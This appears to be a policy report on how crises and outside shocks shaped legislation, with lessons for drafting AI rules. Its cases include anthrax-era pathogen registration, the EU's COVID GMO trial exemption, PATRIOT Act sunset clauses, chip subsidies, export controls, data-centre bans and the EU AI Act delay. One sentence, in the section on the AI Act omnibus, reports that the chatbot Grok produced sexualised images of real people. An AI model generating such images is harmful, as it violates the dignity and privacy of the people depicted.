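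In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. Investigators wanted to know which American laboratories kept anthrax, but no agency had a complete list. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which President Bush signed on 12 June 2002, required everyone who possessed a listed pathogen to register it. It also required background checks on people with access to those pathogens and covered diseases of crops and livestock. The House approved the final text by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0.

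The anthrax letters were a carrier crisis for other parts of the act but not for its pathogen rules, because a pathogen caused the crisis. The act also renewed the fees that drug companies pay the FDA to review new medicines, which were due to expire that autumn and had nothing to do with anthrax.

The registration system is still in force after 24 years, partly because of how Congress divided the work. The statute contains the duty to register, while the health and agriculture departments keep the list of pathogens and must review it every two years. They can add or remove a microbe without Congress amending the law. A drafter could define frontier AI the same way, putting the duty in the statute and the technical threshold in a list that an agency must revisit.

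The law might not have prevented the attack that led to it. The FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that the sender was an Army scientist whose job included working with anthrax. He had died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. Researchers have complained that the security rules slow work on vaccines, but because the law has no expiry date, Congress does not have to consider whether those complaints are justified.

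### A European exemption in 31 days

Some vaccines and gene therapies contain genetically modified organisms (GMOs), for example an altered virus that carries genetic instructions into human cells. Before testing one in Europe, a company needed permission for the trial and then, under two EU directives, an environmental risk assessment and a further consent. The European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, complains in its *Call for more effective EU regulation of clinical trials* that legislators designed these rules mainly for genetically modified plants.

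Countries also applied the rules differently. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1043* (2020) describes some governments using one directive, some the other, and some both at once for different steps of the same trial. A company running a trial in several countries had to apply to several authorities in parallel. Officials had tried and failed to coordinate informally. The pandemic made this old problem urgent because some COVID-19 vaccines in development contained modified viruses.

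Most of the dates and votes in the table come from Parltrack's record of the procedure, *Conduct of clinical trials with and supply of medicinal products*.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March | World Health Organization (WHO) describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| 17 June | European Commission proposes the exemption |
| 8 July | Parliament agrees to use its urgent procedure, 618 to 62 |
| 10 July | Parliament adopts the text, 507 to 67 |
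| 14 July | National governments agree |
| 17 July | Official Journal publishes the regulation |
| 18 July | Regulation takes effect |

The European Union passed the regulation quickly, partly by skipping steps. The lead committee wrote no report, and legislators waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally get to examine a proposal. Members of the European Parliament (2020) rejected all six amendments and adopted the Commission's text unchanged. The regulation also had only five articles and created no new body, which helped. Getting to a proposal was slower, taking three months from the declaration of a pandemic. A text drafted in advance could have saved some of that time.

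The exemption covered only medicines intended to treat or prevent COVID-19. It removed the need for prior environmental assessment and consent, both for trials and when a government allowed emergency use of an unapproved product. Factories that made the medicines still had to follow the GMO rules, every trial still needed authorisation, and companies had to limit any foreseeable harm to the environment. The European Medicines Agency would still assess environmental effects before a product went on general sale.

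The end condition was less clear. The regulation applied as long as the WHO "has declared COVID-19 to be a pandemic", or as long as the European Commission formally recognised an emergency. The WHO had made two separate statements in 2020, declaring an international emergency in January and describing the disease as a pandemic in March. It ended the emergency in May 2023. The Commission treated this as the end of the exemption too, but announced it only on 6 March 2024, in its *Notice from the Commission on the fulfilment of the conditions* (2024). Trials that national authorities had approved before the notice could continue without an assessment, so a company could have obtained approval during those ten months and kept the benefit, at some legal risk. If a condition depends on an outside body, the law should name an official who must declare it met and set a deadline for doing so.

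The Commission then proposed making the change permanent. In April 2023, days before the WHO ended the emergency, it proposed a single EU-level environmental assessment for trials of such medicines as part of a wider reform of drug law. In December 2025 it went further with the proposed European Biotech Act. Trials of advanced therapies containing GMOs would need no environmental assessment if the risk was nil or negligible, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). The company would instead file a declaration with its trial application, and the EU's medicines committee would check it, according to IQVIA's *The EU Biotech Act Part 2* (2026). In June 2026, national governments were considering the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff paper that supports the proposal.

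The permanent exemption would apply to GMO medicines for any disease, but it would depend on their environmental risk. The temporary 2020 exemption covered every GMO medicine for COVID-19, whatever its environmental risk. The Commission justified the 2020 exemption by the emergency, but it now argues mainly that European biotechnology companies are falling behind their competitors.

Inf'OGM's *Biotech Act precaution sacrificed in the name of innovation*, published by a French group that monitors GMOs, argues that the Act continues a gradual move around the GMO directive through special regimes, which began with the 2020 regulation. The complaint has some merit, because supporters of a temporary exemption can later argue that nothing went wrong. But the exemption did end, and the permanent version has to go through the full legislative procedure, which gives opponents time to organise. Both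 sides should be concerned that the 2020 regulation did not require anyone to report how many trials used the exemption or whether any modified organism had escaped. Anyone who wants an exemption to work as a trial run should include that reporting duty in it.

### Kenya's cabinet and the courts

In November 2012 Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food, shortly after a French study claimed that modified maize gave rats tumours. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban lasted a decade.

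By 2022 Kenya was suffering its worst drought in about 40 years, and more than four million people needed food aid. On 3 October, three weeks after William Ruto became president, the cabinet lifted the ban on genetically modified crops, allowing both imports and planting. Imported maize might have eased the shortage, but new seed could not help farmers whose crops had already failed, so the drought was a weaker reason to allow planting than to allow imports. The new government already wanted the change, and that probably mattered as much as the drought.

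The cabinet made the decision in one meeting, but the lawsuits over it lasted years. Farmers' groups and others argued, among other things, that the cabinet had not consulted the public as the constitution requires. The High Court suspended the decision within two months. The Environment and Land Court rejected one challenge in October 2023, and the High Court dismissed others in November 2024. In March 2025, 29 months after the cabinet acted and long after the drought had ended, the Court of Appeal froze imports and planting again while it considered an appeal.

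The government had a strong case on paper, because Kenya already had a biosafety law from 2009 and an authority to assess each crop. But it left its opponents a procedural argument that it could have prevented by consulting the public before the crisis. An AI regulator that expects to waive testing rules for disaster relief, or to impose emergency ones, could consult on the conditions in advance, as it can draft the rules in advance, and keep the results on file.

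### American research on risky pathogens after COVID-19

Experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn what to watch for in nature, are usually called gain-of-function research. It is still disputed whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory, and so whether the pandemic was a crisis unrelated to this field or one that arose from it, but the dispute was enough to change policy.

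The US government had restricted experiments on dangerous pathogens before the pandemic. It stopped funding some of them in October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, and resumed in December 2017 with a special review that covered only a handful of projects. The pandemic then led to changes through both legislation and White House policy. In December 2022 Congress used its year-end spending law to bar the health department from funding work on enhanced pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In May 2024, after years of expert review, the White House published a broader policy that required closer screening of federally funded experiments on dangerous pathogens, to take effect on 6 May 2025.

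On 5 May 2025, the day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order directed agencies to suspend funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. It also directed them to revise the rules on screening gene-synthesis orders, which AI proposals also cover. The White House missed the September deadline, and scientists still had no new policy at the start of 2026.

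Both presidents wanted stricter oversight, but the change of government still left laboratories with less certainty than before. The ban in the spending law was much shorter than either policy, and undoing it would take another act of Congress. The policies work mainly through conditions on federal money, so they barely touch privately funded laboratories. An AI rule that took this route would cover a university with a federal grant but could miss a company that pays for its own research.

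### How the routes compare

| Route | Case | From shock to rule | Who can undo it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section in a larger law | US pathogen transfers, 1996 | 12 months, then 12 more for the detailed rule | Congress | The 2002 system absorbed it |
| Separate law | US pathogen registration, 2002 | 9 months | Congress | Still in force |
| Derogation | EU trials of COVID-19 medicines, 2020 | 4 months, of which 1 after the proposal | Ends by its own terms | Ended as planned, with a late notice |
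| Cabinet decision | Kenya's modified crops, 2022 | One meeting, two years into the drought | The cabinet or a court | Courts suspended it twice |
| White House policy | US risky pathogen research, 2024 | 4 years | The next president | Trump ordered its replacement after a year |

Rules made through the slower routes lasted longer, but with five cases this could easily be luck. The difference may also reflect how much opposition the rules faced, since almost nobody in Congress opposed registering anthrax, while modified crops have had determined opponents in Kenya for years. Executive decisions can also last. Kenya's original ban was also a cabinet decision, and it survived ten years because no government had a strong enough reason to make the effort to lift it.

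A section in a larger bill becomes law only when that bill does. The 1996 section took a year because it was part of the terrorism bill, while a pathogen clause in the PATRIOT Act would have taken six weeks. The choice between a section and a separate law therefore depends mostly on which bills are advancing, and a drafter can prepare for both by writing a section that also works on its own.

### What became of the sixteen sections

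Because the PATRIOT Act was moving through Congress so quickly, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee insisted on a four-year limit for its surveillance powers so that Congress would reconsider them in a calmer atmosphere (Bendix and Quirk, 2013, *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking*). The final Act applied the limit to 16 sections, including roving wiretaps, the business records power and the "significant purpose" test. It made nationwide tracing orders permanent from the start.

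Congress missed the first deadline and extended it twice by a few weeks. On 9 March 2006, one day before the powers would have lapsed, President Bush signed a law that made 14 of the 16 sections permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. The other two, on roving wiretaps and business records, got a new expiry date. Liu (2021) traces what followed in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

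| Due to expire | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended to 3 February 2006 |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended to 10 March 2006 |
| 10 March 2006 | Made 14 sections permanent, extended two to 31 December 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended to 28 February 2010, in a defence spending law |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended to 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended to 27 May 2011 |
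| 27 May 2011 | Extended to 1 June 2015 |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then restored them with new limits to 15 December 2019 |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them expire |

Nine extensions therefore kept the last two sections in force for more than 14 years past their original expiry date. The Senate passed an amended renewal two months after they expired, but President Trump threatened a veto and the bill never became law. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed them as expired four years later. Investigators may still use them in any investigation that began before the expiry date.

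Usefulness doesn't seem to have decided which sections survived. One section let investigators wiretap in a wider range of terrorism cases, and another did the same for computer crimes. In a 2005 report, the Department of Justice, which wanted all 16 sections made permanent, counted four uses of the first and two of the second. Both computer-crime uses were in a single investigation that grew to include drug trafficking. Both sections became permanent. Still, a rarely used power may matter when it is needed, and even some civil liberties groups did not object to these two.

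The drafting also had side effects that nobody seems to have wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* notes that some of the expiring sections restrained the government. One let people sue over privacy violations, so the sunset clause would have ended that safeguard along with the powers it was meant to check. In 2002 Congress added two crimes to the list in one of the temporary sections to carry out treaties on terrorist bombing and financing. Taken literally, the law would have ended those additions too.

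### How well Congress reviewed the powers

A sunset clause guarantees a vote, and its supporters hope it will also lead to a careful review. Congress held nearly two dozen hearings on the controversial powers in 2005 alone. Bendix and Quirk studied what members discussed and found five kinds of failure.

The first was that Congress missed the most troubling power. The PATRIOT Act loosened the conditions for national security letters, which let the FBI demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge. No member mentioned the letters in the floor debates of 2001, and the power had no expiry date. Bendix and Quirk suspect a clerical reason, since the sunset clause covered only one title of the Act and the letters were in another. The FBI issued about 140,000 letters between 2003 and 2005. Congress had already renewed the Act without changing the power when an official audit confirmed the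 scale of its use in 2007.

Next, members responded to protest more than to evidence. Librarians had campaigned against the business records power, fearing that the FBI would collect records of what people read. Congress raised the standard of proof and added protections for libraries. A later audit found only 36 such orders in five years, none for library records, and an average wait of 147 days to get one. Bendix and Quirk call the librarians' fears baseless. That seems too harsh. The librarians were wrong about libraries, but they had also complained that the standard for an order was too low, and the government soon took advantage of that low standard on a far larger scale.

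Congress had also failed to require regular independent audits, so in 2005 members could not get reliable answers to basic questions about how often the FBI used its powers. Congress ordered audits in 2006 but let the requirement lapse in 2009, when the Democrats who had wanted them had a president of their own party. When the audits found problems, Congress mostly left the Justice Department to write its own corrections, which a later administration could withdraw.

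Secrecy caused the fifth and most serious failure. In May 2006, less than three months after Bush signed the renewal, the surveillance court secretly accepted that the business records section allowed the National Security Agency to collect the records of nearly all domestic phone calls. Bendix and Quirk's second paper, published in 2015, covers the later reviews. The Obama administration offered every member a letter explaining the programme before the votes of 2010 and 2011. In 2011 the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee withheld the letter from many Republicans, especially new ones, and leaders in both chambers held no hearings on the renewal. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew the secret but could not reveal it, told colleagues it was "almost as if there are two PATRIOT Acts". Congress renewed the power for four years.

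Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked the programme to journalists in June 2013. A bill to stop the bulk collection failed in the Senate in November 2014, after opponents warned about the terrorist group ISIS. Seven months later, Congress passed new limits, a day after the section's expiry deadline. Public knowledge had not been enough while the programme could continue without a vote, but its defenders had to bargain once it would end unless Congress acted. The expiry dates in 2006, 2010 and 2011 had done little, before members knew what they were voting on.

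All of this concerns secret powers. The failures might be milder for a public rule about AI testing, but the incentives would probably be similar. Bendix and Quirk point out that a legislator risks little by voting for security, since the loss of privacy directly affects few people. Officials who use a power will lobby to keep it, and they hold most of the information about whether it works.

### A lapse in June 2026

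Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a related power, shows that sunset clauses can still end something important. Congress added it in 2008 to let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. This collection also picks up the messages of Americans who write to them. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, and that two years later supporters and critics could not agree on what the resulting numbers showed.

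Congress extended the deadline of 20 April 2026 by ten days and then by 45 more. The House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111 (Washington Times, 2026). Meanwhile, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. The power expired on 12 June.

Collection under Section 702 continued after the power lapsed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid for up to a year, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs had urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. By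 November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the power before the new Congress began. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to do so through the annual defence bill.

When a legal power has an expiry date, whoever has leverage at that time can influence its renewal, and a dispute over one appointment can matter more than 18 years of evidence about the power. Supporters of Section 702 and people who wanted a warrant requirement both had to plan for that.

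### A rule for choosing

The legal route should depend on what the proposal changes. If it relaxes an existing rule for a group that the drafter can define, such as AI tools for one kind of disaster relief, a derogation is quick and leaves the rest of the law in place. If an agency already has the necessary power, an executive decision is even quicker, but the consultation should be documented first. A duty on private companies usually needs a statute, and so does anything that has to survive a change of government. A short text that an existing agency can administer should go into whichever large bill is already before the legislature. A proposal that needs its own register, inspectors and budget is better as a separate law, provided that the emergency lasts long enough to pass it.

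A rule that takes away a protection, or gives officials new power over people, should expire unless legislators renew it. Three to four years is reasonable because it allows time to collect evidence while some of the original legislators are still there. A rule that makes companies build something lasting, such as a reporting system, should have a review date instead, because few firms would invest properly in meeting a duty that might expire in three years. The 2002 pathogen law takes this approach with its list.

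An expiry clause needs some drafting of its own:

- It should name each power it covers, wherever that power appears in the act, and leave the safeguards out.
- An independent auditor should publish a report at least six months before the date, and the duty to audit should last as long as the power.
- The government should have to disclose any legal interpretation that widens the power, at least to every legislator who will vote on it.
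- The text should settle what happens to investigations, trials or permits already under way, with a final date for those too.

Supporters of a rule that restricts a rich industry should be wary of any expiry date, even where the general advice favours one. In 2005 the Justice Department argued for keeping its powers, and 14 of 16 became permanent. A licensing rule for frontier AI might have no such defender, and its opponents would only need to prevent a vote. A review that cannot end the rule automatically would give its supporters better protection against a bad rule. An expiry date makes more sense for a rule that exempts AI developers, because the companies that benefit will ask for renewal and the people who bear the risk may not be organised.

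Sometimes a bill cannot get the votes without a sunset clause. Accepting one is then usually worthwhile, but the date is negotiable, and it should not fall in the last weeks of a Congress, when leaders can put a renewal into a bill that nobody has time to read. If the emergency has no clear end, as with COVID-19, a fixed date with one permitted extension is safer than a condition that depends on another organisation's announcement.

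## Where outside shocks have already moved AI policy

Since 2020, a chip shortage, a war, rising electricity bills and a trade conflict have each helped change the money, hardware or rules that AI depends on. AI did not cause these shocks, though data centres are now part of the reason some electricity bills are rising. These cases are closer to AI than those involving wiretaps, bank data and modified viruses, whose lessons may not carry over.

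### Chip subsidies that came before the shortage

On 10 June 2020, Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to pay companies to build chip factories in the United States. Warner's office (2020) justified it on grounds of national security, secure supply chains and jobs, and Peterson (2020) described it as a response to growing international competition.

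By the time the chip shortage began to stop car factories, around the end of 2020, the subsidy programme was almost law. Carmakers had cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and when buyers returned, chipmakers were busy supplying laptops and phones. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that a version of the programme had passed the Senate in July as an amendment to the annual defence bill, about six weeks after its introduction. President Trump vetoed the defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021.

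Congress had created a programme but given it no money. The shortage worsened during 2021, while the two chambers argued over a much larger bill on competition with China. In August 2022, a cut-down version became the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in grants for factories.

The shortage therefore can't explain the programme, but it may well have helped with the money, because supporters could point to car dealers with nothing to sell. The evidence for this is only moderate. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *CHIPS for America Act* (2022), Cornyn was still arguing from national security and the loss of factories to Asia. Chip companies were also lobbying hard, and Intel postponed the ceremony for its new Ohio factory while Congress hesitated. The planned spending also didn't match the shortage very well. Car factories mostly lacked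 cheap, older types of chip. Congress reserved $2 billion for those, while the Commerce Department planned to spend about $28 billion of the factory grants on the most advanced types, which include the chips that train AI models.

Companies that took CHIPS Act grants accepted conditions that Congress would have struggled to impose on the whole industry. They may not spend the grants on buying back their own shares, and for ten years they may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China. Soon after a broad child-care plan failed in Congress, the Commerce Department required companies seeking more than $150 million to explain how their workers would get child care. The conditions did not cover the safety of AI systems that would run on the chips. The government can also change the terms later, as it did in August 2025, when the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining grants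 into a government stake of about 10% in the company.

The AI provisions of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act were mostly about research. Congress listed AI among the technologies that a new branch of the National Science Foundation should fund, and told the standards agency, NIST, to expand its work on safe and trustworthy AI. Much of this only authorized spending, and Congress later provided far less than the act allowed. An AI bill included in the defence act of January 2021 had already required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published this voluntary framework in January 2023.

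### From Russia to China

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, required licences for many more goods going to Russia. It also issued two new foreign direct product rules, which let the United States control products made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so this kind of rule lets American officials restrict chips made in Taiwan or South Korea.

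The basic tool dates from 1959. In 2020 the Commerce Department adapted it to stop foreign factories from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. On 3 February 2022, when it was already considering new restrictions on Russia, the department reorganised and renamed the tool's four existing versions, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Officials therefore had three weeks, and probably longer, to prepare. They also didn't need a vote, because Congress had given them broad powers in the defence act it passed in 2018.

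On 7 October 2022, the bureau used several of the same tools to stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines to make them.

| Tool | Origin | Russia, February 2022 | China, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of foreign-made products going to named organisations | 2020, for Huawei | New version for named Russian military users | Extended to 28 Chinese organisations linked to supercomputers |
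| Control of foreign-made products going to a whole country | New for Russia | Wide range of goods | Advanced chips and parts for supercomputers |
| Limits on Americans helping foreign projects | Older, mainly for weapons programmes | Not a main tool | Extended to work at advanced Chinese chip factories |
| Exemption for countries with similar controls | New for Russia | EU countries, Japan and others | None until a later rule, in December 2024 |

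The war had more influence on the form of the China controls than on the decision to adopt them. In March 2021, before the war, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended keeping advanced chipmaking machines from China. In August 2022, the Commerce Department wrote to Nvidia requiring licences to export its best AI chips to China or Russia. In a speech that September, three weeks before the October rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, cited the controls on Russia as proof that export controls could do more than prevent the spread of weapons. He called them a new strategic asset. The speech is good evidence that the Russian controls gave officials confidence, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have held back, since they had already used a similar rule against Huawei.

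Trade conflict later loosened some of these controls. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed course in July, after China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over the magnets. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

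### Electricity bills and data centres

American household electricity prices rose by about 30% between 2020 and 2025. The causes included more expensive gas after the invasion of Ukraine, new power lines and storm repairs. Data centres contributed in some places. The independent monitor of the mid-Atlantic power market blamed data centres for most of a steep rise in the cost of reserve capacity. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that prices had recently tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. This case therefore falls between a carrier crisis and one caused by AI.

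Limits on data centres predate the AI boom. Amsterdam paused new ones in 2019. In June 2025, Texas passed a law requiring large new users of electricity, including data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. The state's grid had failed in a winter storm in 2021, which gave legislators a reason unrelated to AI to worry about reliability. That month, Oregon legislators also told regulators to charge data centres separately from other customers, to protect households from the cost of serving them.

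Proposals to stop data centre construction had more trouble at first. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) reported in June 2026 that state bills were struggling to pass, while efforts by towns and councils were succeeding. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and state legislators were wary of following New York, which had adopted the first statewide pause on new very large data centres.

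The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 quickly changed local policy on data centers. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 local ballot measures in 13 states. Voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November and backed tighter controls in 46, though some of the 46 were votes against proposals that would have encouraged construction.

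Candidates who had promised to stop or pause data centre construction statewide won the governorships of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas, and the winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*, report that states whose newly elected governors made such promises account for about 40% of the country's planned data centre capacity. They also count at least 17 outright local bans on large data centres. The Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% in a day as investors prepared for tighter regulation. On 9 November, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its pause until the end of June 2027.

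Construction has changed much less. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that local bans had delayed 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts that developers expected to open in 2027. One reason may be that some bans have nothing to delay yet. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes local and state governments adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. A developer can also move to the next county. Statewide pauses could have a much larger effect, but the governors who promised them don't begin their terms until January 2027, and some may need their legislatures to agree.

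Nobody seems to have measured how many of these votes were about electricity bills. Greenwood lists water, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure among residents' concerns, and some voters may just dislike AI or the companies behind it. Electricity bills gave campaigners a link they could state in one sentence, and cities already had zoning laws to amend. Big technology companies were strong opponents in the state capitals but did not control the city councils.

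A pause on data centres restricts the supply of compute, as some AI safety advocates want, but it does so for every use, including video streaming and hospital records, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model. Its supporters and the safety advocates may therefore disagree once states find a way to protect household bills.

### Europe delays its own AI rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025.

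In July 2025, the European Commission ruled out any delay to the AI Act, but by November it had proposed one in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that amends several laws at once.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Legislators who helped write the Act warn against softening it to please President Trump |
| 3 July 2025 | Nearly 50 heads of European companies ask for a two-year pause |
| 4 July 2025 | Commission's spokesman rules out a pause |
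| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the omnibus |
| 24 November 2025 | Lutnick offers lower steel and aluminium tariffs for softer digital rules |
| 7 May 2026 | Governments and Parliament reach a provisional deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the text |
| 29 June 2026 | National governments approve it |
| 27 July 2026 | It takes effect, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun |

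The spokesman had said "there is no grace period, there is no pause," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Why his employer then changed its position is disputed.

The official explanation is that preparations were late. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set out its reasons, cite the slow writing of technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. They also mention competitiveness, but not trade. The two European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have kept up to date. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems. But the April deadline had already passed when the Commission refused a pause, so lateness is probably not the whole explanation.

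Worry about competitiveness had been growing since 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on Europe's weak economy. In their letter, described in Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, the chief executives warned that unclear and overlapping rules could harm Europe in the "global AI race". In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

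American pressure was harder to see. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) described it as early as March. In June, the United States raised tariffs on European steel and aluminium to 50%. Eleven days before the Commission's proposal, *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (The Irish Times, 2025) quoted a senior EU official as saying that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. EU officials feared a trade war and the loss of American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine, so the war in Ukraine, which had led to tighter export controls in 2022, may have helped to loosen AI rules in 2025.

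Lutnick's public offer on steel, reported by Euronews (2025), came five days after the proposal, so it can't have caused it. Teresa Ribera, a vice president of the Commission, answered that the digital rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Her denial is weak evidence, because officials have reason to deny giving in to a foreign government. The evidence that trade pressure influenced the proposal is mainly its timing and the word of an unnamed official, while European companies openly asked for a delay and largely got it. Concern about competitiveness probably mattered more, though American threats would have added to it.

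The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, simplified registration and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. Legislators weakened only one duty already in force, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, concludes that they rolled back none. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff understand AI, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The duties on general-purpose models, the closest thing in the Act to rules for frontier AI, kept their starting dates.

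Some parts of the law became stricter. After the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026, legislators used the omnibus to ban AI systems that make such images without consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is in the headline of *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament's press release on the vote. Legislators also shortened the grace period on transparency rules for generative AI systems already on sale, from a year in the draft that The Irish Times described to four months in the final law.

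Critics of the EU's provisional deal on its AI rules said Europe was giving in to the big technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and leave too heavy a burden in place. More changes may follow, as the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised further "deep cleaning" of digital law in November 2026 (European Commission, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*).

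The AI Act was open to delay because its duties began two years after it passed and depended in practice on standards that others had to write. When the standards were late, the duties were postponed. Under the American mortgage law of 2010, late rules would not have postponed the duties, because the statute's requirements would have applied without them. A drafter who expects pressure to delay a duty should likewise write it to apply even if the detailed rules aren't ready.

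### Whether money and security move more easily

| Measure | Earliest proposal | Outside shock | Vehicle | Result | Evidence that the shock mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip subsidies | June 2020 | Chip shortage | Defence act, then the CHIPS and Science Act | $52.7 billion | Moderate for the money, weak for the programme |
| US chip controls on China | March 2021 or earlier | Invasion of Ukraine | Agency rule | Limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Moderate for the method, weak for the decision |
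| Limits on data centres | 2019 or earlier | Rising electricity bills | Local votes and state action | Hundreds of local bans, statewide pauses in New York and Oregon | Moderate, but other complaints played a part |
| EU delay of AI duties | Mid-2025 | Trade conflict and worry about competitiveness | Digital omnibus | Delays of 12 and 16 months | Moderate for competitiveness, weaker for trade |

All four proposals existed before the shock had its full effect, and all relied on an existing law or power. Each also had supporters with a direct interest in it, and none required persuading the public that AI might be dangerous. Chip companies wanted subsidies, security officials wanted controls, residents wanted lower bills and less noise, and European companies wanted more time.

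Money and security measures moved more easily than safety duties on AI developers. None of these outside shocks produced a new duty to test a model or report an accident. The EU, the only place where such duties already existed, postponed them under the pressure. The new ban on sexual images is a safety duty, but it was a response to harm caused by AI. California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025 without an outside shock.

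The four cases are weaker evidence for a general rule than they seem. When Congress funded chip factories in 2022, hardly anyone had a finished bill on the safety of frontier models, so such a bill could not have lost to the subsidies. The subsidies may have passed because they were ready, and an equally well-drafted safety duty might have passed too. The four cases were also chosen because each shock was followed by a change in AI policy. Many other shocks had no visible effect on it, including the American bank failures of March 2023 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

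There are still good reasons to expect the difference to last. Recipients of a subsidy will lobby for it, while the taxpayers who fund it barely notice the cost. Security officials can often act under existing powers without a vote. A duty on developers imposes costs on a few rich companies, whose help the government may want during the crisis, and the public doesn't see the accidents it prevents.

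One way around this is to make a safety duty a condition of public money. A relief bill that paid for AI tools in hospitals could require suppliers to report serious failures, as the chip grants required companies to limit their expansion in China. The condition would not bind developers that didn't want public money, and officials could drop or rewrite it later, as they did with Intel. But it would give an agency some practice in receiving accident reports, and a form that a later law could extend to everyone.

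## What AI proposals already exist and how complete they are

By September 2026, Congress had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Someone who needed legislative text within a week could copy most of it from an existing bill, but would still have to add important parts, usually including the funding.

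All the federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to introduce them again, though anyone can reuse the wording.

### A bill to test models

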